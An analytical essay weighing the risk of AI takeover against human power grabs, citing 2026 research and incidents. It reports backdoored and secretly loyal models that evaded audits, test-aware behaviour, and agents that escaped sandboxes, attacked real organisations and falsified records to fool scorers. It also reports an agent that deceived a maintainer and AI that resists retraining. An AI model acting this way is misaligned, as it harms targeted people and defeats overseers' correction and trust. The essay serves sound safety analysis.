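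In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to comparing AI training with evolution. They co-founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that gradient descent is more like learning than like evolution because it changes the whole network directly. Evolution can change only an animal's genome, which contains nothing the animal learns during its life. If a child grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, we can be fairly sure that the child will learn to condemn it too.

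Harms accepts that human foresight is an important difference between AI development and evolution. Evolution couldn't train people in a world with condoms, so they didn't come to want descendants above all else. Developers can at least try to prepare AI for new situations, but he doubts they will foresee technologies nobody has invented, and he doesn't see the companies making a serious attempt.

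Barnett and colleagues also object that no observation seems to count against MIRI's theory. They argue that if an AI's friendly behaviour is consistent with hidden hostility, so is a coworker's gift of homemade cookies, which could be part of a plot to poison the office. The comparison is good, though we trust the coworker partly because we already know a lot about why people bring cookies to work. Barnett and colleagues also think the bad behaviour MIRI cites looks human, not alien. A commenter replied that this is little comfort, since a human who became superintelligent might well be dangerous too.

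### Whether mistakes show up in time

The optimists' other main objection is to the idea that people get only one try at alignment. Barnett and colleagues point out that there is a wide range of power between AI that can't resist people at all and AI that can defeat everyone. Microsoft is already in that range, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same range, giving people time to watch for problems and fix them, as they have with successive language models.

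A long argument under the essay by Bensinger and colleagues addresses the same question with an analogy about dragons. A defender of the pessimistic view imagined a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. Whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to mature, the city has to learn from a weak dragon how to control a strong one, and it gets only one test of whether it learned correctly. An opponent agreed that the risk is never zero but saw no reason to think the lesson would probably fail. The opponent argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that differences between two situations matter only if they affect the thing you care about.

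The defender replied with a hypothetical in which two dozen things change once AI is strong enough to take over. Developers see early signs of 12 and are clever enough to imagine 6 more, which leaves 6 surprises, one of which could be fatal. The opponent answered that the danger depends on whether the AI is working against its developers. If it is, it will choose to misbehave exactly when they can't stop it, so a good test record is very weak evidence that it is safe. If it isn't, the surprises are ordinary engineering problems. The opponent saw no particular reason why methods that prevent scheming in weaker systems should suddenly fail once AI can take over.

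In what seems to be the narrowest form of the disagreement, each side has a sound argument. Pessimists say that tests can't be trusted if the AI is already hostile and knows it is being tested. Optimists say that somebody has to explain how it became hostile without anyone noticing while it was still too weak and clumsy to hide it.

One participant estimated that three years with AI of roughly human ability, before anything far more capable arrived, would make AI takeover about a third as likely, reducing an estimate of 90% to 30%. People could use those years to have AI do alignment research, and Belrose and Pope similarly expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. A commenter on *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose*, a reply by the researcher Steven Byrnes, wrote that this process can continue indefinitely if each generation makes sure that the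 next one has the right aims. If each generation can only prevent the next one from doing damage while people get useful work out of it, the process may break down at the first task that is too hard for humans to check.

Access to a model's internals should help with the checking. *AI is easy to control* emphasizes that developers can inspect and change every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. But *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* argues that there is a huge gap between having those numbers and understanding them, and that researchers are closing it slowly. Byrnes adds that future AI may keep learning after release, as people do, so the system people use a few years later may differ from the one developers tested. Belrose answers that developers can let a model learn in many environments during testing and see what happens.

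### Five chances to avoid disaster

The reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't rely on any one of these arguments. In the reviewer's view, five separate protections would all have to fail for misaligned AI to destroy or disempower humanity. Harms checked his understanding of these protections with the reviewer before criticising them.

| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does, if the earlier ones haven't | Risk remaining |
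|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods, and companies use them | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch AI doing something frightening and ban it in time | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

The reviewer thinks ordinary training will probably work because rewarding a model for behaviour people like should produce a model people like, and today's models are mostly friendly. If that fails, researchers can read a model's written reasoning, build lie detectors, and test the model with fake opportunities to take over. The reviewer would also be very surprised if AI went from harmless to unstoppable without an alarming failure in between, and expects that a dramatic enough failure would lead to a ban.

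Harms's best objection is that the reviewer counts some evidence twice. The third row assumes that rewarding good behaviour in many environments has already failed, yet several of the reviewer's reasons for optimism in that row are versions of the same method. Lie detectors and staged opportunities don't have this problem, but they only reveal that an AI is misaligned and don't fix it. Harms suggests that treating both rows as one step would be more natural, and that step would need a 91% chance of success to give the same answer.

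Many people who would give each of the two alignment rows 70% would hesitate to give the combined step 91%. If the reviewer gave the combined step 70%, the final risk would be 8.6%, more than three times as high. If alignment were certain to fail and the other three numbers stayed the same, the risk would be 29%. MIRI's figure also assumes that governments don't act, and removing the possibility of a ban would raise the risk to 72%. The two alignment rows change the answer by a factor of 11, so they account for most of the gap between the reviewer and MIRI.

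Bensinger and colleagues are also less hopeful about warnings. They expect that the first AI systems to try deceiving their testers will be bad at it, and that some observers will conclude the behaviour is nothing to worry about. Even an unmistakable warning might not lead to a ban if the economy already depended on AI.

### When one company succeeds and another fails

So far both sides have mostly treated alignment as something that humanity either solves or doesn't. Byrnes supposes, for the sake of argument, that there is an easy technical solution, and still considers a catastrophic AI takeover likely because someone could decline to use it. He expects some AI to be under close human supervision and some to be out of control and ruthlessly seeking power. Which would win depends on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence. He leans toward pessimism but admits that reasonable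 people can disagree.

Suppose five companies build superintelligence and each has an 80% chance of aligning it, independently of the others. All five succeed only 33% of the time. They almost never all fail, so in nearly all of the other 67% of futures, some systems are aligned and others aren't. Real companies copy one another's methods, so they are more likely to succeed or fail together, but mixed futures would still be common, and competition could make them more common. Harms notes that if a safe system costs more or performs worse than an unsafe one, companies in a race may never adopt the safe one.

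In a mixed future, either danger could come first. A misaligned system from one company could take over, or the head of another company could use an aligned system to stop it and then keep the power needed to do so. If attack is much easier than defence, one misaligned system might be enough to cause disaster. Harms imagines a single power-hungry rogue holding humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all life on Earth. If defence is easier, four well-behaved systems might contain a misaligned fifth. Who builds superintelligence matters a great deal in this future, unlike in MIRI's picture.

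People may also be able to live with misaligned AI. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI to dislike gambles. A misaligned AI that wanted to make paperclips might then prefer a modest, guaranteed supply to a small chance of turning the universe into them, so people could pay it not to rebel. Risk aversion should be easier to train than good values, because it is a broad target and developers can reward it accurately. If this worked, even people who are pessimistic about alignment should think AI takeover less likely. But a dictator could also pay his AI not to rebel, which would let him stay safely in power even if alignment had failed.

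### Obedient AI and AI that refuses

Even if alignment is easy, somebody has to decide what to align AI to. Much of the field aims for AI that people can control, partly because this seems much easier than aligning AI with what is morally good, as *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* observes. An AI that does what its operators want and lets them correct it has no reason to take over, but it would also give a would-be dictator the obedient workforce they need.

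Harms has a related objection to training AI on human approval. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery. He thinks a truly aligned AI would sometimes reject what people want when it isn't in the interest of their more enlightened selves. Such an AI might refuse to help with a coup, but it would need moral judgement of its own.

*Why ASI alignment is hard* gives arguments for and against aiming for a superintelligence that is broadly trustworthy rather than precisely obedient. We may be better off with a trustworthy one. But moral judgement is difficult to build and verify, and a complicated, ambiguous mandate makes it easier for harmful goals to develop during training. Such a mandate could also let an AI persuade itself that it was treating people well enough while it put something else first, as humans often do.

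A narrower design would be an AI that follows orders except when they would help someone seize power illegitimately. It wouldn't need a complete theory of morality, but it would need to recognise a power grab. Obeying the law wouldn't be enough, because a power grab can be legal. An AI that tries to stop a power grab is also very different from one that only declines to help, because it would have to be allowed to act against the people in charge.

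Critics worry that an AI which refuses orders will also refuse correction. How serious this is depends on whether its developers can retrain it.

| What the AI does | AI takeover | Power grab |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys whoever controls it | Less likely, because people can correct it | More likely, because no worker refuses |
| Refuses illegitimate orders but accepts retraining | Less likely, for the same reason | Less likely, unless the plotter controls the retraining |
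| Refuses illegitimate orders and resists retraining | More likely if its values or judgement are wrong | Least likely |

An AI that refuses to help with power grabs but accepts retraining is probably the best choice against a president who has to rely on an independent company's AI. It offers much less protection against the head of that company, who could order his staff to train the refusals away. Making the AI resist such retraining would stop him, but it would also stop honest developers from fixing a serious flaw.

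A rough calculation can show how much of that danger would be worth accepting. For the forecaster who gives a power grab a 23% chance once alignment is solved, refusals that halved this chance would prevent a power grab in 11.5% of those futures. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the refusals would be worthwhile as long as they caused an AI takeover in fewer than 11.5% of those futures. Someone who thinks AI takeover is ten times as bad could accept it in only about 1%. MIRI would expect takeover far more often than that from any superintelligence that resists correction, whereas people who think training shapes goals reliably might expect it less often.

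## Experiments and incidents that bear on alignment

People who think training reliably shapes an AI's goals expect it to behave the same way in tests as elsewhere, and expect auditors who look for a hidden aim to find it. Pessimists expect neither. Researchers can check both predictions on today's AI systems, and several did in 2026. Less controlled evidence came in the summer of that year, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills.

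### Secret loyalties that auditors missed

The worry that a hidden loyalty could survive every check goes back to the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024. Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, which are harmful behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. The backdoors survived safety training, and training directly against the bad behaviour could hide it without removing it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, describe later findings that about 250 doctored documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a medium-sized model, but that a fairly simple check of a model's internal activity can detect sleeper agents like those of 2024. It is not yet known whether that check would catch a model trained to defeat it.

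A secret loyalty is harder to look for than a backdoor, because it serves a person and needn't have a fixed trigger or result. Lamerton and Roger built a limited version by training three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 on about 60,000 invented conversations. They trained the models to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician if acted on, and to act as ordinary assistants in all other conversations. At every size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that should have set it off, and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that shouldn't have.

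They then audited the models with five methods that need no access to a model's internals, such as asking it directly or writing the start of its answer for it. They collected 30 answers for each method and model.

| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty | The same, with the doctored conversations diluted |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
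| What sets this loyalty off, but not whom it serves | 0% | 0% |
| Whom it serves, but not what sets it off | 0–17% | 0–3% |

The 17% rate is useful to an auditor because it means that five of 30 direct questions got a revealing answer, and one might be enough to start an investigation. Auditors worried about a coup could also guess whom a model might be loyal to, since the candidates are mostly chief executives, heads of government and people close to them. But when doctored conversations made up an eighth or less of the training data, no method got more than one revealing answer in 30.

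Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how worrying they were. When one in eight conversations in the training set was doctored, seven got the highest rating, and five of those were doctored. When one in 32 was doctored, three got the highest rating, and one of those was doctored. This check would help against an outsider who tampers with a company's data, but much less against a chief executive who decides who may see the data. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a cleverer attacker could write training data that looks innocent.

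The experiment gives reason to raise estimates of both AI takeover and human power grabs. If someone can plant a loyalty that auditors can't find, a power grab becomes easier. The result also suggests that auditors could miss a bad aim that arose by accident, and in that case there might be no doctored conversations to find. But the models are small, and they missed three in ten of their chances to act on the loyalty. Encouraging an extremist in a chat is also very different from running an army or passing a loyalty on to the next generation of AI.

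In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools for finding hidden behaviours in AI models. They planted one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty, in each of 56 models, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat, the ten guesses included the right one 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another AI write many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58%.

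The investigator's success depended heavily on how the models had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned it from documents describing it. The tool hardly helped with models that had learned from example conversations and were then trained not to confess by the stronger of two methods. Belrose and Pope base their argument partly on developers' ability to inspect every number in a network, but tools that read or changed the models' internals raised the success rate only from 40% to 47% on some of the easier models, and helped little or not at all on harder ones.

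These results also make both dangers look more likely, but probably power grabs more, since a plotter can deliberately train an AI to resist audits. The investigator was a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better. But the investigator knew that every model had something to find, while a real auditor who finds nothing has to decide when to stop looking.

### Behaviour under observation

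Test results are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it might be in a test.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also checks its models' internal activity for signs that they think they are being tested. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript of an audit, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for not saying whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how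 much.

Anthropic had tried to measure the effect of test awareness on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing the internal signals that go with it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company as saying that this modestly increased some bad behaviour, particularly going along with misuse, and had little effect on the rest. The model may be more willing to help with misuse outside tests, or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises suspicious requests, including those from real criminals. Mowshowitz thought it shouldn't be very hard to find out which.

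Suppressing internal signals may also understate the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to give a visible sign when it treats a prompt as a test. Telling the model it wasn't being tested made the sign almost disappear, while changing its internal activity worked less well.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers a more sceptical explanation for some worrying test results, suggesting that models which appear to scheme may partly be giving researchers what they seem to want. In one experiment, researchers pushed a small open model's internal activity toward sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. This raised the model's awareness of being tested about as much as pushing it toward scheming did.

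Test awareness raises the odds of AI takeover somewhat, because good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It would also help someone plotting a power grab, whose AI could hide a secret loyalty during audits. The sycophancy result should lower the odds of takeover a little, since a model performing for researchers isn't following a plan of its own. It is less reassuring about power grabs, because an AI that quickly notices what the people in charge want could be useful to a dictator.

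### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, agents escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to the versions customers use.

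Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research examined the records with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Their main goal was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

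Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% falsified some records, always on a small scale. According to their written reasoning, they were trying to fool the scorer, but the check they were trying to beat didn't exist. METR found none trying to fool people.

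The incident mainly raises the odds of AI takeover. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the incident, partly because cheating was sometimes rewarded. Pessimists expect training on rewards to teach this sort of unintended lesson. But the agents were aiming for a passing score, and in OpenAI's early experiments, the settings used in its products could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. The incident also bears on power grabs, because OpenAI expects human attackers to copy these teams of agents. However, someone plotting a power grab would have to keep such a team on task, and OpenAI failed to do that in this incident.

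The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error had left them connected. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

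Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for much of what happened, but less so for Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 attacked strangers because it was sure it was being tested, which is the reverse of auditors' usual worry that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. These incidents slightly raise the odds of an AI takeover. They hardly change the odds of a human power grab, except that a plotter might get an AI to do real harm by telling it the situation isn't real.

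*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately given agents internet access, so none of them escaped. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

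Mistakes in the instructions also made some of these tasks look impossible, but agents misbehaved even when they could have succeeded honestly. AISI can't say when the agents understood that the people were real. Willingness to deceive strangers to complete a task raises the odds of both AI takeover and human power grabs, since it would be equally useful to a misaligned AI and to an AI working for a plotter. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day of AISI's disclosure, OpenAI revealed that two more of its models had escaped tests.

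The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name suits agents that pursue an assigned task by means nobody wanted. That is a milder failure than the one MIRI fears most, in which the AI isn't trying to do what it was asked at all.

Optimists hope that weak AI will misbehave clumsily enough for people to notice and fix the cause. The agents were clumsy and people did notice, but slowly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27 and that staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20. Anthropic had reached two victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

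### The limits of testing current models

None of these systems had a real opportunity to take over the world, so nobody has seen what they would do with one. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. Experiments with planted behaviours measure how well auditors find a hidden aim, but they can't show how often training produces one by accident.

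More testing helps only up to a point. If testers see no serious failure in 100,000 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. That still allows up to about 30 failures per million tasks, and with a superintelligence one could be catastrophic. The calculation also applies only to situations like those in the tests. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs of various models found one in which Mythos 5 attacked a real organisation, while Mythos 5 misbehaved in a fifth of its runs in AISI's exercise.

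Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accepts that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognize tests more often than the company believes. It treats deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a secret loyalty, as a separate risk and rates it low. Bad results don't necessarily carry over to superintelligence either, because developers might learn to stop rewarding cheating long before they build it.

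### Updating on a result

Suppose a forecaster gives alignment a 70% chance of being solved, and then sees a result that is twice as likely if alignment is hard. For simplicity, "hard" means here that researchers will fail to solve it. Her odds were 7 to 3 in favour of success. The result doubles the second number, so they become 7 to 6:

P(solved | result) = 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 2 × 0.3) = 7 ÷ 13, or about 54%

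The same result has very different effects on the three imaginary forecasters introduced with the formula for the takeover-to-grab ratio, if their other beliefs don't change.

| Forecaster | Alignment solved, before | After | Ratio, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 5% | 2.6% | 66 | 132 |
| Middle | 70% | 54% | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Optimist | 90% | 82% | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Everyone's ratio of AI takeover to human power grab doubles, because the odds against alignment double. But the pessimist's probability of AI takeover rises only from 76% to 78%, while the middle forecaster's rises from 15% to 23%. The middle forecaster's probability of a power grab falls from 16% to 12%.

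A secret-loyalty experiment could also change what she expects people to do with aligned AI. If it raised her probability of a power grab, given solved alignment, from 23% to 30%, her overall probability of a power grab would return to 16% and her ratio would be about 1.4.

Anthropic has made an update of this kind, though without numbers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because the incidents made the company less certain.

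The disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI overlap too much to count as three separate results. All three came from hacking tests with safeguards switched off, many of the tasks were impossible or seemed so, and Mythos 5 was involved in two of the three. Someone who had learned about one of them should have been much less surprised by the others. Doubling the odds against alignment once for each disclosure would therefore overstate the evidence, taking the middle forecaster's probability of alignment from 70% to 23%.

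### Why the camps read the same result differently

People can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about whether a result is twice as likely if alignment is hard. Here are three ways to read the OpenAI incident, with invented probabilities, for someone who starts at 70%.

| Reading | Chance of such an incident if alignment will be solved | If it won't | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rewards produces aims that nobody wanted | 30% | 90% | 44% |
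| Almost any current AI would cheat on a broken test | 90% | 95% | 69% |
| Problems show up early, in plain language, and developers can fix them | 60% | 40% | 78% |

A pessimist about alignment will give the most weight to the unwanted aims, while an optimist will point to the impossible tasks and the hundredfold reduction. Someone who holds the misuse-centred view may care most that a team of agents could break into a well-defended company at all. That capability makes power grabs and other misuse more likely, but it is little evidence about alignment.

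Passed tests should count as evidence too. If a model has an 80% chance of failing a test when alignment is hard and a 40% chance when it isn't, its chances of passing are 20% and 60%. A pass should therefore raise a 70% belief that alignment isn't hard to about 88%. This is one way to put the complaint by Barnett and colleagues that nothing seems to count against MIRI's theory. Someone who treats every failure as confirmation that alignment is hard and every pass as meaningless usually has the probabilities wrong.

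Failures that would be rare either way are an exception, because seeing one can change a belief far more than not seeing one. Suppose an audit catches outright plotting 2% of the time if alignment is hard and 0.1% of the time if it isn't. Catching it would be 20 times as likely if alignment is hard, so it would lower confidence that alignment isn't hard from 70% to about 10%, while a clean audit would barely change it. A pessimist can consistently dismiss a hundred clean audits of this kind only if a hundred audits would rarely catch plotting even when alignment is hard. If each had an independent 2% chance of catching it, at least one would do so about 87% of the time, so a hundred clean audits should count as some evidence that alignment isn't hard.

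## Measurements of AI progress and the effect of takeoff speed

Tests can reveal problems in AI systems, but people need time to fix them before more capable systems arrive. A fast takeoff shortens that time, which makes AI takeover more likely. A fast takeoff also makes power grabs more likely, because whoever commands the leading AI project gets further ahead of everyone else. Davidson gave this reason in an interview with 80,000 Hours when he named speed as a big risk factor for power grabs.

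A slow takeoff gives courts, rival companies and safety researchers time to react, but it also gives a ruler time to entrench himself. Davidson says Venezuela's executive coup took ten to twenty years. A government that gradually replaced its police, officials and soldiers with obedient machines might never do anything sudden enough to provoke resistance.

Faster AI progress widens the gap between two companies' AI systems, even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. For example, one company might follow the same path as another, three months later. If research becomes ten times faster and the follower stays three months behind, the leader's advantage grows to 3 × 10 = 30 months of progress at the old pace, making the difference between their systems ten times as large.

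### Time horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues for METR, 2026) measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

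This is very fast, but in the most extreme kind of takeoff, the doubling time itself would keep shrinking. Ten doublings would take five years if each took six months, but only about 27 months if the first took six months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before.

The trend seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time too.

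Doubling an AI's time horizon doesn't always require the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that AI has almost as much trouble with tasks that take people 2 minutes as with tasks that take them 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed that easier range by March 2025. If their horizons have doubled at least as fast since then, their underlying ability has probably been improving faster than before.

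Most of these tasks have answers that software can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

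AI's weak judgement affects the ratio of AI takeover risk to the risk of human power grabs. If AI sped up alignment research as much as everything else, a fast takeoff would leave humans less time to check the results but wouldn't reduce the amount of alignment research done. But designing a good test for hidden aims looks a lot like the work that METR's staff found useless when AI did it. If AI remains much better at making models more capable than at detecting their hidden aims, a fast takeoff makes AI takeover more likely.

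### Faster progress inside Anthropic

Time horizons don't show why AI is improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to explaining this, because METR staff had access to internal data. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research.

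METR bases its estimate of Anthropic's progress partly on an internal index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

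In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, explains why doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes partly from training with more computing power and partly from better methods, and AI has sped up only the methods. If methods normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a required speedup of anywhere from two to three times.

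Researchers also need computers for their experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally:

speed of improvement in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays fixed, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about twelve.

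Researchers who work ten times as fast may produce only twice as much progress, in which case a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace, not thirty. The last column of the table converts the lead into time horizons, using a doubling time of 3.6 months as the old pace.

| Speed of progress | What a three-month lead is worth at the old pace | Leader's time horizon compared with the follower's |
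|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 1.8 times as long |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| Three times as fast | 9 months | 5.7 times |
| Ten times as fast | 30 months | About 320 times |

The thirty-month lead requires AI to keep accelerating its own development. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson found that better models add much more research labour than he had expected. The extra labour has also doubled the pace of progress without a matching increase in computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Even without runaway acceleration, he expects full automation to make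 progress two to three times as fast, and thinks society couldn't handle that.

The doubling may also have a more ordinary explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread running since 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models had no such acceleration then, but had a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the same training method later. If so, its pace may have doubled once and have no particular reason to double again.

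Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, rejects a related theory that Anthropic made a single big jump with its Mythos model and then returned to its normal pace. He says the theory could fit the public models, but not the unreleased ones. This is a good argument against a single jump, but nostalgebraist describes a lasting change of pace, which the unreleased models don't contradict.

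A faster pace also makes slow oversight less useful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that opinion almost four months after July 15. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made progress in that time that would previously have taken nearly eight months.

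### Pretraining loss

The most striking measurement is of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own code. Their log-perplexity, a standard measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

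AI capabilities don't necessarily improve seven times faster when loss does. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

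The indexes also haven't followed the sudden change in OpenAI's loss. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish technology site Techkoll, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation for the change itself. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and released a model that combined two years of research. Several larger training runs followed in quick succession. gw doesn't insist that this is right, but thinks other explanations have to beat it. If gw is right, the sharp fall in loss is mostly delayed progress and should slow down once OpenAI has caught up.

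METR's work inside Anthropic is therefore the best evidence of the three for a fast takeoff, because it connects the acceleration to AI doing research. The time horizons are good evidence that very capable AI could arrive soon, and the loss data are the easiest to explain as a one-off. Together they make a doubling or tripling of the old pace quite believable, but a tenfold increase is still an extrapolation.

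### When one company gets far ahead

In June 2026 Cotra explained how a company could overpower governments even if its AI were aligned. A company that was a few months ahead when AI matched human researchers could soon have systems too powerful for ordinary institutions or rival AI to defend against.

The company could then gain power over a government by supplying it with AI. If the AI put the chief executive's orders above the normal chain of command, the government would in effect be employing double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military. This argument doesn't assume that the AI has aims of its own, so it makes power grabs look more likely but not AI takeover.

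The strength of the argument depends on the size of the lead. A company with the equivalent of a six-month lead would have better hackers and strategists than its rivals, but the rivals' AI would still be useful for defence. If the lead were equivalent to thirty months, the rivals' AI might no longer be useful for that. Current measurements support the beginning of Cotra's story much better than its end.

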